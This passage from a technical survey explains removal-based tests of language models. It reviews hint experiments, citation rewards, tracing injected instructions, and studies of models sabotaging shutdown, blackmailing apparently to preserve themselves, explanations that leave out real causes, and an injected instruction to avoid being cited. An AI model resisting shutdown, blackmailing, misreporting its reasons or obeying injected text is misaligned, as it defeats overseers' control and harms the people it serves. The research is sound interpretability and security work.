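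MechLight's lead may be partly circular. It chooses its attention head by comparing the two candidate answers and favouring the one the model gave. In these prompts, knowing which answer the model gave is enough to identify the source that the highlights are supposed to find.

The weak results for feature ablation may not apply to removing whole sentences. Replacing one token with padding leaves most of a passage intact and puts an unfamiliar symbol in it. The test also used small models and covered only short answers from a single source that contradicts the model's memory.

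### Testing a model's own account of its reasons

Many users ask the model why it gave an answer, and changing the input can test its explanation. *A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time* (Luo, Nahian and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from Matton and colleagues (2025). GPT-3.5 chose between two candidates for a nursing job and preferred the woman in 74% of 100 trials. When the researchers swapped the candidates' genders and left the rest of their descriptions alone, it preferred the other candidate, who was now the woman, in 70%. Its explanations mentioned skills and age but never gave gender as a reason.

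Pawar and colleagues tested models' explanations on two tasks with invented inputs. In the first, a model read 18 facts about each of 100 clients, chose one of 13 financial advisers for the client, and named, in order, the three facts that had most influenced its choice. In the second, it rated the risk of each of 100 prompts from 1 to 5 and named three types of risk. Each prompt combined an ordinary request with three or four risky passages, such as profanity, a request for illegal advice, or an attempt to get round a model's safety rules (a jailbreak).

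The study's eight models include GPT-5.4 four times, with reasoning switched off and set to low, medium and high. The other four are Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash.

For each factor, the researchers calculated the same three-run frequencies for necessity and sufficiency as before. To test necessity, they replaced a fact about the client with the most different valid value, or deleted a risky passage from the prompt. They then compared both scores with the model's explanation:

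| Average over the eight models | Choosing an adviser | Rating risk |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation of stated order with necessity | 0.349 | 0.431 |
| Correlation of stated order with sufficiency | 0.354 | 0.580 |
| Responses omitting a factor with higher necessity | 57.6% | 25.8% |
| Responses omitting a factor with higher sufficiency | 58.1% | 8.9% |

Random orders would have an average correlation of 0. With three untied factors, swapping two neighbours in a perfect order gives a correlation of 0.5. The explanations therefore contain some information about what influenced the decisions, but not enough to trust the order. Correlations for individual models ranged from 0.014 for Haiku 4.5 to 0.755 for Gemini 3.5 Flash, both when rating risk.

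A perfect result may have been impossible. The instructions told the models to consider both whether changing a factor would alter the outcome (necessity) and whether the factor alone would determine it (sufficiency). These criteria often rank the factors differently, so one list can't always match both.

The last two rows of the table count the responses in which at least one uncited factor scored higher than the weakest cited one. In the adviser task, the strongest uncited fact had an average necessity of 0.698, close to the 0.731 of the fact cited first. The three cited facts together averaged 0.584, slightly higher than the 0.561 average of the three strongest uncited facts.

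In the risk task, jailbreak attempts were the most common reason given in the models' explanations, although harmful requests had more effect on the ratings. Someone who relied on these explanations to adjust a monitoring system could easily change the wrong part.

More reasoning helped GPT-5.4 choose which factors to cite. By the sufficiency measure, omissions in the adviser task fell from 76% with reasoning off to 60%, 48% and 40% at the low, medium and high settings. In the risk task they fell from 25% to 3%. The order of the cited factors didn't improve as steadily.

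### How the type of change affected the result

Pawar and colleagues repeated part of the adviser test with a second method of removal. *Contrast substitution* inserts the most different valid value, and *blank removal* inserts "[UNKNOWN]". For Opus 4.6 and Haiku 4.5, the average necessity scores were:

| Method | Fact cited first | Fact cited second | Fact cited third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contrast substitution | 0.615 | 0.438 | 0.322 |
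| Blank removal | 0.531 | 0.335 | 0.254 |

Both methods give the same order, which makes the downward trend more credible. But the scores depend on the method, so a necessity score of 0.5 means little without a description of the change.

A third method, used in the risk task, serves as a control. It replaces a risky passage with a different one of the same type, which should hardly affect the rating. The rating still changed in about 31% of runs, whether the model had cited that risk first, second or third. This test used only Opus 4.6 and Haiku 4.5. Across all eight models, deleting the lowest-ranked of the three cited risks changed the rating in only 22% of runs, which may be no more than the effect of any edit to the prompt.

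### What three runs and invented clients limit

With three valid runs, a factor's score can only be 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1. Such coarse scores matter most for the omission rates in the adviser task, which compare the highest of 15 uncited scores with the lowest of three cited ones. The highest of many rough scores tends to be too high by chance.

Suppose that changing any one of the three cited facts alters the decision 60% of the time, and changing any one of the other 15 alters it 30% of the time. The model has cited exactly the right three. But with three independent runs per fact, there is about an 80% chance that changing at least one uncited fact alters the decision in more runs than changing the lowest-scoring cited fact does.

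The real runs were probably less random, because the researchers set the temperature to zero. But if repeated runs are nearly identical, running three instead of one adds little information. The study also compares each altered run with a single original decision, and doesn't report how often the decision changes when the prompt is unaltered. The 57.6% and 58.1% could therefore include many apparent omissions due to chance. The problem is smaller in the risk task, where there are few uncited factors to choose from. The average correlations over 100 inputs are also more reliable.

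Invented inputs make it possible to change one fact at a time, but the results may not apply to real clients. The researchers drew the facts from fixed lists and checked only 30 samples across both tasks for realism. Real incomes, savings and net worth tend to rise together, so a model can often infer one from the others. Changing only one might then have little effect, even if wealth was the main reason for the decision. Contrast substitution can also create very unusual clients, such as someone with the lowest income and the highest net worth.

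### Adding a hint and reading the explanation

Researchers can also test stated reasons by adding something that should influence the answer. A typical experiment has four steps:

1. Ask a question and record the answer.
2. Ask it again with a hint that favours a particular answer.
3. Select the cases in which the model switched to the hinted answer.
4. Count how many of its explanations acknowledge the hint.

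Luo and colleagues trace this line of work to Turpin and colleagues (2023), who found that social stereotypes sometimes influenced models without appearing in their stated reasoning. They also cite Chen and colleagues (2025), who found that hints often influenced advanced reasoning models without appearing in their stated reasoning either.

Later experiments are larger. *Lie to Me* (2026) tested 12 models on 498 questions with six types of hint. The models switched to the hinted answer in 10,276 of the 35,856 runs with hints (29%), and the researchers then checked whether those responses acknowledged the hint.

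Some switches in such experiments happen by chance. If a model randomly changes its answer to a question with four options, it has a one-in-three chance of choosing the hinted one. The hint didn't cause that switch, so the explanation needn't mention it. A recent version of the test, in *CRoS* (2026), reduces this problem by using open-ended questions, where a random match is unlikely. It also uses only wrong hints, and only questions that the model answered correctly without a hint.

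The standard for acknowledgement varies too. The hints in *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) include a Stanford professor's opinion, and any reference to a professor or to Stanford counts as acknowledgement. *CRoS* requires the explanation to state that the hint influenced the answer. An explanation that mentions the professor but states that the advice was ignored would meet only the first standard. *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026), which tests closed models on medical questions with right and wrong hints, searches the explanations for fixed word patterns. These differences make acknowledgement rates hard to compare across experiments.

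Luo and colleagues used 2,000 multiple-choice questions to measure how often models acknowledge a hint that changed their answer. After a correction for chance, Qwen3.5-9B acknowledged the hint in 22.5% of the cases where it had switched answers (95% interval 14% to 32%), and Gemma-4-12B in 12.0% (5% to 21%). When the researchers told the models to ignore the user's opinion, the rates fell to 1.9% and 0%, respectively. This may be because acknowledging the hint would then mean admitting to disobeying the instruction. Both models are small, so the results are weak evidence about the most capable systems.

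A hint experiment can show that an explanation leaves out a cause, but it doesn't test whether the reasons the model gives affected its answer.

### Removing what the explanation leaves out

Luo and colleagues also use removal to make the answer consistent with the explanation. A second model lists the pieces of information in the prompt and removes those that the explanation doesn't cite as reasons. The original model then answers the shortened prompt. If gender affected the choice of nurse but the explanation didn't mention it, the new answer can't depend on gender.

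This raises the acknowledgement rate to 100% by definition, because the procedure deletes every hint that the model fails to mention. In a more independent test, another model predicts the original model's answer to a related question, with and without seeing the explanation. The score is the share of prediction errors that the explanation eliminates. Before the procedure, the score was −0.083 for Qwen and −0.190 for Gemma, so the explanations made the predictions worse. Afterwards, the scores were 0.211 and 0.125. The improvement is encouraging, but the intervals for both new scores extend down to zero.

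The procedure can also make answers worse. If a model correctly takes a patient's allergy into account but leaves it out of its explanation, deleting the allergy from the context could make the explanation more accurate but the answer worse.

### Training models to predict removals

Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, tried to improve explanations by training models on the measured effects of removing part of the prompt. They added hints such as "Hint: A" to multiple-choice questions and recorded how Qwen3-8B answered with and without them. They then trained a copy of Qwen3-8B to predict whether removing the hint would change the answer and, if so, what the new answer would be. For comparison, they trained Llama-3.1-8B to make the same predictions about Qwen3-8B.

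| Model making the predictions | Whole prediction correct | Score for predicting whether the answer changes |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, trained | 83.4% | 87.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, trained | 58.1% | 70.5 |
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 8.9% | 44.4 |

The last column averages the F1 scores for changed and unchanged answers. It is the fairer comparison for the untrained model, which predicted a change only 8.6% of the time. About half of the answers stayed the same, so the untrained model's 8.9% seems too low to be explained by bad predictions alone. Some of its replies may also have been in the wrong format.

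Li and colleagues argue that Qwen predicts its own behavior better than Llama does because it has privileged access to its own workings. A simpler possible explanation is that a trained copy of Qwen can predict Qwen's answer without the hint by working out its own answer to the question, which will often be the same. Llama has different knowledge and will make different mistakes. The result shows that models can learn to predict the effects of these removals, but not that they do so by observing their own reasoning.

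The training also covered only one kind of hint on one kind of question. Before relying on such a model for other evidence, a tester would first have to compare its predictions with what happens when that evidence is actually removed. Li and colleagues likewise recommend checking models' descriptions of themselves against more rigorous methods when the stakes are high.

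## Using removal tests to investigate errors and unsafe behaviour

People who run language models can use removal tests to catch wrong answers, choose citations, trace malicious text and work out why a model misbehaved. A removal score isn't enough on its own for any of these tasks, because it shows only what affected the output.

### Checking and improving answers

If the sentences that led to an answer don't support it, the answer may well be wrong. Cohen-Wang and colleagues built an automatic check on this idea:

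1. Llama-3-8B answers a question from the full context.
2. ContextCite ranks the sentences by their influence on the answer, using 256 runs.
3. The same model reads only the top-ranked sentences and says whether they establish the answer.
4. The probability that it replies "yes" becomes the answer's score.

They tested this on 1,000 questions each from HotpotQA and Natural Questions, measuring how reliably right answers scored higher than wrong ones. The scores separated right answers from wrong ones substantially better when the model received only the top-ranked sentences than when it received the whole context.

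In another experiment, the model answered the question again from the selected text. The experiment used the top two to 16 sentences for HotpotQA and the top eight to 128 for Natural Questions, and average F1 rose on both datasets. For HotpotQA, the model received the whole of each short document containing a selected sentence.

The text behind a wrong answer can produce a right one when the rest of the context is deleted. Cohen-Wang and colleagues explain that a model can find the right sentences but misread them because other text distracts it. Deleting the other text doesn't help if the model relied on the wrong sentences.

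The experiments compared the selected text only with the full context, so some of the gain may come simply from a shorter prompt. An ordinary search engine could select the same number of sentences without 256 runs, and comparing the two selections would show what the removal scores add.

The check can also hide evidence against an answer. Suppose the model wrongly answers "2016" in the version of the footbridge example with a withdrawn newspaper report. The report has the highest score. The sentence giving 2014 and the one about the withdrawal have negative scores, because they make "2016" less likely. If the check gives the model only the top-ranked sentence, the model will probably approve the wrong year. Including the sentences with the most negative scores would reduce this risk.

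Correct answers can also fail the check. If the model answered from memory, the top-ranked sentences may have little to do with the answer. Cohen-Wang and colleagues give the example of a response that says "He was born in 1990. He is 34 years old." The age follows from the birth year the model has just written, so ContextCite may find no source for the age in the context.

### Choosing citations

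A model can also use removals to choose its own citations. Chuang, Cohen-Wang and colleagues (2025), in *SelfCite*, reward a citation if the model can't easily make the same statement without the cited text but can make it from that text alone. For a statement *r*, a context *C* and a set of cited sentences *E*, the two parts of the reward are

$$\text{drop} = \log p(r \mid C) - \log p(r \mid C \setminus E)$$
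$$\text{hold} = \log p(r \mid E) - \log p(r \mid C)$$

The probability with the full context cancels when we add them:

$$\text{reward} = \log p(r \mid E) - \log p(r \mid C \setminus E)$$

For the train to Leeds, the rewards for citing different sentences after "platform 4" would be:

| Cited sentences | Probability with only these | Probability without these | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| timetable | 0.78 | 0.85 | −0.09 |
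| timetable, notice | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.98 |
| timetable, notice, closures | 0.90 | 0.10 | 2.20 |
| all four, including the café | 0.90 | 0.10 | 2.20 |

The timetable fully supports the answer, but citing it alone gets a negative reward because the notice repeats the fact. Adding the irrelevant café sentence does not lower the reward. Because the reward does little to discourage long citations, Chuang and colleagues reject any citation of more than 384 tokens unless it is a single sentence.

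Chuang and colleagues started with LongCite-8B, a version of Llama-3.1-8B that other researchers had trained to cite sentences. For each statement, the model generated ten possible citations, about five of them distinct on average, and the procedure kept the one with the highest reward. They then trained the model to prefer these citations to its original ones. Because the preferred citations tended to be longer, they padded the shorter originals with random nearby sentences so that the model wouldn't simply learn to cite more.

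They tested the results on the LongBench-Cite benchmark, which covers five sets of long documents. GPT-4o judged whether the cited text supported each statement and whether every cited passage was relevant, and an F1 score combined the two judgements.

| Method | Average citation F1 | Average citation length in tokens |
|---|---|---|
| LongCite-8B | 73.8 | 83.5 |
| choosing among ten citations | 77.5 | 93.4 |
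| training | 77.9 | 105.7 |
| training, then choosing among ten | 79.1 | 94.7 |

The full procedure raised the score by 5.3 points. LongCite-8B had already learned from labelled citations, but the method also improved a version of Llama-3.1-8B that had learned to cite from ContextCite's output instead, from 65.7 to 71.5.

The reward measures how much a source caused the model to make a statement, while GPT-4o rated how well the source supports it. The gain suggests that the two often coincide, but they can differ. In the pump example, the sentence about reporting faults would get a high reward as a citation for the wrong answer of 30 days. If the model can state a fact without the source, as with the moon's diameter, even a source that fully supports the fact gets a reward close to zero, and tiny differences in reward determine which citation is chosen.

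### Tracing injected instructions

In prompt injection, attackers hide instructions in a web page or document that a model will read. After a bad output, an investigator wants to know which passage caused it.

Cohen-Wang and colleagues report a detection rate of more than 95% for ContextCite. That figure comes mostly from one attack on Llama-3-8B, where ContextCite ranked the planted text first in 90 of 91 cases. For two kinds of attack on Phi-3-mini, the rates were 90% and 85%, with only about 20 examples of each.

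In one of the misses, the planted instruction added a single wrong detail to an otherwise ordinary answer, so other sentences had more influence on the answer as a whole. Scoring only the wrong words might have identified the instruction. In another, Phi-3-mini refused to summarise an article, and ContextCite attributed the refusal to a sentence about a protester who had set himself on fire. The model also refused when the planted text was absent, so that sentence was probably the real cause.

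Leave-one-out does badly when an attacker repeats an instruction, as it does with any repeated text. Wang, Zou and colleagues (2025), in *TracLLM*, search for a fixed number of passages, usually five:

1. Divide the context in half, and keep halving the pieces until there are more than five groups.
2. Score each group.
3. Keep the five groups with the highest scores and discard the rest.
4. Halve each remaining group and return to step 2. Stop when every group is a single passage.

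With 200 passages, the search starts with eight groups of 25 and takes six rounds.

TracLLM runs this search three times, scoring the groups differently each time. The first search measures how probable the output is from the group alone, the second how far the probability falls when the group is missing, and the third how much the group adds in 20 random orders. A passage's final score is the highest it receives from any search that returns it, and TracLLM reports the five passages with the highest final scores. For the random orders, it averages only the largest fifth of the effects. Suppose the footbridge context contains only A, B and D. B helps only when A is already present, so its ordinary Shapley value is 1/2, but the average of its largest effects is 1. Averaging only the largest effects makes evidence that works only in combination easier to find, although the scores no longer divide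 the credit fairly.

In one test, Wang and colleagues inserted the same malicious instruction five times into documents of about 11,000 words. In another, they planted five false texts in the database from which a system retrieved 50 passages. The table shows how many of the passages reported by each method were malicious, and how long the search took with Llama-3.1-8B on a server with four A100 processors.

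| Method | Repeated instruction | Time (seconds) | False texts | Time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 17% | 192 | 24% | 33 |
| Shapley sampling | 68% | 456 | 82% | 152 |
| ContextCite, 500 runs | 72% | 411 | 83% | 180 |
| Each passage alone | 94% | 4 | 87% | 2 |
| TracLLM | 94% | 404 | 89% | 144 |

Giving the model each passage alone worked almost as well as TracLLM with about 1% of the computation, because one copy of the malicious text was usually enough to produce the bad output. This method failed when the attack needed two passages together. In a test of such an attack, using GPT-4o-mini and a measure of text similarity instead of probabilities, it found 14% of the malicious passages, while TracLLM found 95%.

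An investigator could therefore first test each passage alone, then delete the suspect ones and run the model again. If the bad output persists, TracLLM's search is worth the extra time. Wang and colleagues confirmed their results by deletion. With three copies of the instruction in each document, deleting the five passages that TracLLM reported reduced the attack's success rate from 77% to 3%. With ten copies, they repeated the search until the output changed, which took about two searches on average.

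Asking a model to name its sources is faster than running removal tests but easier to defeat. GPT-4o's citations for the repeated instruction were right 74% of the time. When the malicious passages also included an instruction not to cite them, accuracy fell to 56%.

Wang and colleagues prove that TracLLM will find every responsible passage when any one of them is enough to produce the output, or when the model needs all of them. The search must also look for at least as many passages as are responsible. The full footbridge example fits neither case, because C is enough alone while A and B work only together. The guarantee would not cover an attack with that structure.

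### Influence and permission

Injected instructions are more dangerous when they reach agents, models that can take actions such as sending emails or making payments. *CausalArmor* (2026) applies leave-one-out to an agent's next action. It removes the user's request, which most removal tests keep fixed, and separately removes each piece of untrusted text, such as a web page. In normal use, the request should influence the action most. When attacks succeeded on AgentDojo, a benchmark for injection attacks, the request's influence collapsed and the injected text's influence rose sharply.

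However, a high score for outside text doesn't prove an attack. *Influence Is Not Authority* (2026) warns that causal signals can make legitimate tool use look like an attack. Suppose a user asks an agent to pay an invoice with an eight-digit account number. Without the invoice, the agent has about a one in 100 million chance of guessing the number, so the invoice's leave-one-out score could be about 18. Removing the user's request might have much less effect, because an agent that sees an unpaid invoice may offer to pay it anyway. The invoice determines where the money goes, but the user authorised the payment. Leave-one-out scores don't measure authorisation, so a guard also needs rules about who may authorise what.

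### Why models resisted a shutdown

Researchers also use removal tests to investigate why models behave unsafely. Palisade Research, an AI safety organisation, reported that some models sabotaged a shutdown mechanism so that they could finish a set of maths problems. This could reflect a drive to survive or confusion about which instruction took priority.

Rajamanoharan and Nanda, in *Self preservation or instruction ambiguity*, tested these explanations with Gemini 2.5 Pro in a similar scenario. The model requests one problem at a time, and along with the third it learns that its next request will shut the machine down. It complies if it makes that request immediately. Each version of the scenario had 1,000 runs:

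| Version | Compliance |
|---|---|
| shutdown interrupts the task, with no advance notice | 7% |
| the user says in advance to allow a shutdown | 84% |
| the user says that shutdown takes priority over everything else | 100% |
| the same, but the model will also be wiped and replaced | 100% |
| shutdown comes after the task, with the original instructions | 100% |

In many of the other 93% of runs, Gemini took milder actions than sabotage, such as submitting answers early or saving results. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini complied every time in the last three versions, with 500 runs of each.

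In this scenario, the conflict with an unfinished task was necessary for the resistance, because every model complied when the shutdown came after the task. It wasn't sufficient, because the models also complied before finishing the task when the instructions gave shutdown priority. The threat of replacement wasn't necessary, since Gemini resisted without it, and it wasn't sufficient to cause resistance when the instructions were clear. But Rajamanoharan and Nanda added the threat only to the clear instructions, which the models already always followed. With the original instructions, it might have increased the resistance.

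An explicit order can also suppress a motive without removing it. A commenter on the post argued that the models may have recognised that avoiding shutdown would help with their task, but given more weight to a clear instruction. The version where shutdown comes after the task is better evidence against a drive to survive, because it adds no order and still removes the conflict between finishing the task and allowing shutdown. But it doesn't answer the commenter's point, since a model that resists shutdown only to finish a task has no reason to resist once the task is done. Rajamanoharan and Nanda allow that the models may have a mild preference for self-preservation, and conclude that this scenario is too sensitive to wording to measure it.

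In Palisade's follow-up, clearer instructions reduced the resistance but did not eliminate it. When Rajamanoharan and Nanda tried Palisade's wording in their version of the scenario, it also worked less well than their own wording. BlueDot's *Shutdown resistance revisited* describes a small replication that used Palisade's code and o4-mini. The model interfered with the shutdown in about 15 of 100 runs with Palisade's instructions, and in none of 100 with instructions modelled on those of Rajamanoharan and Nanda. With only 100 runs, the true rate for the second set could still be as high as about 3%.

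### When one sentence changes the whole scenario

Deleting a sentence from a story about a model's own shutdown can change how the model interprets its task, whereas deleting one from a question about a footbridge mainly removes a fact. Rajamanoharan and Nanda gave shutdown priority and also told Gemini to keep requesting problems, because it sometimes treated doing nothing as the way to accept a shutdown. The rise from 84% to 100% therefore reflects at least two changes, and the experiment doesn't separate their effects.

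A model may also treat the scenario as a test or a puzzle. Rajamanoharan and Nanda used a language model to review Gemini's reasoning in the runs where it didn't comply. The possibility that the shutdown message was part of the challenge came up in 33% of those runs without advance notice and 89% of those with it.

The percentages, which correspond to roughly 307 of 1,000 runs without the notice and 142 of 1,000 with it, don't establish whether the notice made the shutdown look more like a puzzle. The notice may instead have resolved other kinds of confusion, so that most of the remaining failures came from runs in which Gemini suspected a puzzle. To tell these explanations apart, the researchers would need to count how often Gemini suspected a puzzle in the runs where it complied.

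When an edit changes a model's behaviour, it helps to check whether the edit also changed how often the model mentions being tested. This check is imperfect because a model can treat a scenario as a test without mentioning it. A control edit also helps, such as deleting a harmless detail as long and dramatic as the threat.

### Investigations of newer models

In *Why did my model do that*, Aditya and Gerson used the same approach to study why Kimi K2.5, an open model, sometimes reveals a company's secrets. The model was asked to improve an email asking investors for money. Among the company's files, it found a legal review showing that the main client, a government agency in Myanmar, used the product to surveil an ethnic minority. In 65% of runs, the model added concerns about this to the email.

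Replacing the surveillance material with routine content reduced the rate to 0%, so the behaviour depended on that material. Removing only the ethical content reduced it to 35%. Removing only the legal concerns, or only the risk to investors, lowered it by about 10 percentage points. The rate fell to about 3% only when Aditya and Gerson removed several of these factors together. As with repeated evidence, one reason for speaking up could partly replace another. Changing the country from Myanmar to Sweden made a difference only once several stronger reasons were gone.

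The recipient mattered even more. The model disclosed the problem in 88% of emails to the company's board, 29% of those to a reporter, 23% to a regulator and 11% to landlords. Aditya and Gerson infer that the model responds to the recipient's financial stake in the company. The rates fit that explanation, but changing the recipient also changes the kind of disclosure. Telling a board about its own company's problems is routine, while telling a reporter is a leak, and a cautious model might avoid leaks regardless of the recipient's financial stake.

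The model mentioned a possible test in fewer than 10% of runs. Aditya and Gerson excluded those runs from the analysis, although the model behaved almost identically in the others. Working out what an edit changes is a harder problem, and they name it as the main weakness of their method. For instance, removing the ethical content also makes the legal review less alarming and the whole scenario less dramatic.

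*Would This Change Your Answer* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) automates the process with a system called CHIVE. It samples 30 responses to each prompt and uses one model to spot unexpected behaviour. An agent then tries 5 to 15 edits to the prompt, and another model judges how well the results support the agent's explanation. In one case, CHIVE traced a coding mistake by Google's Gemma to misleading parameter names.

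Karvonen and colleagues trust the measured effects of the edits but not the explanations, which may omit important details or be partly wrong. With 30 responses per prompt, even the measured effects are imprecise. If a behaviour occurs about half the time, an edit has to change its rate by about 25 percentage points to be clearly distinguishable from chance. Since the agent may try 15 edits, an investigator should also retest the decisive edit with newly generated responses.

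Karvonen and colleagues also tested whether tools that read a model's internal activity help predict the effects of the edits. Claude Opus 4.8 predicted the effects no better with any of three such tools than from the conversation alone. Most of the behaviours were simple mistakes or odd choices, so the tools might be more useful for investigating deliberate deception. For now, the researchers recommend treating causal claims based on these tools as suggestive and, ideally, checking them by changing the prompt or the model's internal activity.

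## What a removal result says about how the model reached its answer

When deleting a sentence changes a model's answer, the answer depended on that sentence, but the test doesn't show what the model did with it. Even if the deletion had no side effects, explaining how the model used the sentence requires two more premises that a removal test doesn't establish. One is that no other procedure would have produced the same answers, and the other is that the model handled the shortened prompt in the same way as the full one.

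### Different procedures with the same answers

Suppose one model answers the footbridge question by looking for a sentence that states the reopening year (C), and calculates the year from A and B only if it finds none. A second model tries the calculation first and looks for a stated year only if the calculation fails.

| Kept, with or without D | First model uses | Second model uses | Answer from both |
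|---|---|---|---|
| none, only A, or only B | no sufficient evidence | no sufficient evidence | cannot tell |
| C, with at most one of A and B | C | C | 2014 |
| A, B | A and B | A and B | 2014 |
| A, B, C | C | A and B | 2014 |

The two models give the same answer for all 16 selections of sentences. But with the full context, the first takes its answer from C and the second from A and B. The tester could tell them apart by changing the year in C to 2016, because only the first model would then answer "2016".

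Different procedures can give the same answers even when the tester changes the years. A third model might calculate the year, also look for a stated one, and answer with the stated year if the two differ. It would use all three sentences where the first model uses only C, but their answers would always match, so no test based on the answers alone could distinguish them.

Looking inside the model helps, but may not show how it reached its answer either. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, studied networks small enough that they could check every candidate explanation. They found several circuits (subsets of a network's components) that reproduced the same behaviour, and several algorithms that fitted the same network.

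Internal tests also need controls. Eftekharizadeh (2026), in *What Would Falsify It?*, tested whether models use a misleading cue when they later explain the answer it caused. In one model, altering a pattern of internal activity that represented the cue had a clear effect. But altering a pattern found in the same way from scrambled cue labels reproduced 61% to 76% of that effect, so most of it did not depend on which answer the cue had suggested.

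### When a claim about behaviour is enough

For many purposes, it doesn't matter how the model reached its answer. If swapping two candidates' genders changes which of them a model recommends, the employer has a problem regardless of how the model made the choice. An engineer choosing documents for a system needs to know which ones keep its answers correct, and a customer who got a wrong answer about a warranty needs to know which sentence to check.

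In *Uncovering the Representation Geometry of Minimal Cores in Overcomplete Reasoning Traces*, Chowdhury and Manocha (2026) describe the goal of their removal tests as "behavioral rather than mechanistic". This seems the right goal for most tests of context too, because other people can check a claim about behaviour by running the same prompts, while a claim about an unseen procedure is often untestable.

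The procedure matters when the tester wants to predict something that the test didn't cover. The first two footbridge models behave identically unless C contains a wrong year. In that case only one repeats the mistake, and a tester who had only deleted sentences couldn't predict which.

### A removal can change the route

A model may answer a shortened prompt in a different way than it answers the full one. Researchers have seen something similar when they disable components inside models. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) reports that when one attention layer was disabled, another layer's effect grew and partly made up for the loss. It is then unclear whether to credit the output to the layer that was active in the intact model or to the one that compensated. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) found such compensation in several models, though it was imperfect and noisy.

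*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) offers another interpretation. The later component may already have been opposing the disabled one in the intact model, so that disabling the earlier one only removes that opposition. If so, some apparent compensation isn't a new route.

The problem is greater for models that reason before answering, because each removal can lead to new reasoning. Even irrelevant text can change the reasoning. Rodionov, Garipov and Yakushev (2026), in *Reasoning Shift*, gave models 400 olympiad-level maths problems, with and without a long passage of Shakespeare in front. The passage cut Qwen3.5-27B's average reasoning length from 28,771 tokens to 16,415 and its accuracy from 74.5% to 67.8%. In another test, with an unrelated problem earlier in the conversation, one model's reasoning was 74% shorter.

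Much of the reasoning that disappeared was checking. In tests with Qwen3-32B on easier problems, the passage shortened the reasoning before the first candidate answer by 12% and the reasoning after it by 36%. Rodionov and colleagues also took nearly finished reasoning, removed the last 64 tokens and let the model continue. It stopped reasoning within the next 64 tokens in 21% of cases when the prompt contained only the problem, and in 46% when 16,000 tokens of irrelevant text came first. The preceding reasoning was the same in both cases, so the irrelevant text itself made the model more likely to stop.

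Deleting an irrelevant document could therefore correct a wrong answer by giving the model more room to check its work. The document would have affected the answer, but the tester would be wrong to conclude that its content had misled the model.

### Influence that passes through the reasoning

With an open model, the tester can measure how much of a document's influence passes through the reasoning. Suppose a model answers "yes" in 70% of runs with a document in the prompt and in 20% without it. The tester then deletes the document but keeps the reasoning the model wrote with the document present, and the model answers "yes" 55% of the time. Of the document's total effect of 50 percentage points, 35 remain through the reasoning and the other 15 require the document itself.

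In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) used 40 questions with hints that favoured a wrong answer. They took reasoning that never mentioned the hint and added more and more of that reasoning to a prompt without the hint. The hinted answer usually became more common gradually rather than jumping at one sentence. A deleted part of the prompt can therefore still influence the answer through reasoning that doesn't mention it.

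*Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025) proposes tracing influence from the context through each generated token, because methods that ignore the intermediate reasoning can give incomplete or misleading scores. People who test closed models usually can't see or replace the reasoning, so they can measure only the total effect of removing context.

### Removing steps from the model's own reasoning

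Zhai, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Thinking is Enough?*, applied leave-one-out to reasoning that models had already written. They deleted one step, kept all the later ones, and forced an immediate final answer. They called a step critical if deleting it changed a correct answer to a wrong one. The table shows the percentage of critical steps in competition problems (MATH-500) and grade-school problems (GSM8K):

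| Model | MATH-500 | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 8.3% | 0.0% |
| QwQ-32B | 0.1% | 3.0% |
| R1-Distill-7B | 0.5% | 4.4% |
| Qwen3-30B-Thinking | 0.2% | 8.9% |

For every model and set of problems, at most 8.9% of the steps were critical. The paper's method section implies that the same model gave the forced answer, but another passage attributes it to a "judge".

These figures don't rule out that the model used the other steps. Suppose its reasoning is "6 × 8 = 48", then "48 + 7 = 55", then "The answer is 55". The model used the first step to write the second, but deleting the first still leaves the answer stated in the text. Another result from the same study suggests that this was common. When Zhai and colleagues kept only the last 5% of QwQ-32B's reasoning, the right answer was still recoverable in every MATH-500 case they tested.

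The figures also don't measure how much of a prompt's context is necessary, because the problem itself stayed in the prompt throughout. And they don't mean that more than 90% of the steps could be removed together. Chowdhury and Manocha deleted steps one after another from shorter reasoning by several models. They could remove 46% of the steps on average, and the models kept their original answer in 86% of cases.

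Zhai and colleagues also cut off the end of the reasoning and made the model answer from the steps that remained. In six of the eight combinations of model and problem set, the first step was enough for at least half of the solutions. But they tested nothing shorter than one step. A model that could solve the problem without writing any reasoning would have produced the same result, so the first step may have contributed nothing.

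To find out whether a step influenced the rest of the reasoning, the tester has to delete that step and everything after it, then let the model continue. In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) did this 100 times for each sentence in 20 solutions to hard maths problems. Sentences that set out a plan or reconsidered an earlier step had the most influence on the final answer. When they instead forced the model to answer immediately, calculations seemed most important. A calculation can be necessary for the answer even if the plan had already made the model almost certain to do that calculation.

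A model may also write the deleted idea again a few sentences later, so Macar and colleagues regenerated the text until the idea stayed out. They used this method on four models' reasoning in a scenario where the models blackmail someone, apparently to preserve themselves. Sentences such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations" were easy to remove, and removing them barely changed how often the models blackmailed someone.

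Macar and colleagues take this as evidence that self-preservation wasn't the motive. It is good evidence that those sentences didn't drive the decision, but a motive could shape a model's plans without appearing in its reasoning. Removing the threat to the model from the scenario would test the motive more directly.

### What the impossibility results rule out

Some widely used attribution scores don't reliably show even how a model behaves. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved this for methods with two properties. A method is complete if its scores φⱼ add up to the difference between the model's output for the input *x* and its average output over a set of baseline inputs *X*:

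$$\sum_j \phi_j = f(x) - \mathbb{E}[f(X)]$$

An attribution method is linear if, whenever the output is a sum of functions of single features, each feature's score depends only on its own function. SHAP and integrated gradients have both properties.

Suppose a lending model uses only income. It gives an applicant who earns £50,000 a 0.7 probability of approval, and the baseline applicant, who earns £20,000, a probability of 0.4. Completeness fixes the score for income at the difference, 0.3. A second model could give the same two probabilities but become less likely to approve people as their income rises above £50,000. Income would get the same score in both models, so the applicant can't tell from the score whether earning slightly more would help.

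The theorem rests on these assumptions:

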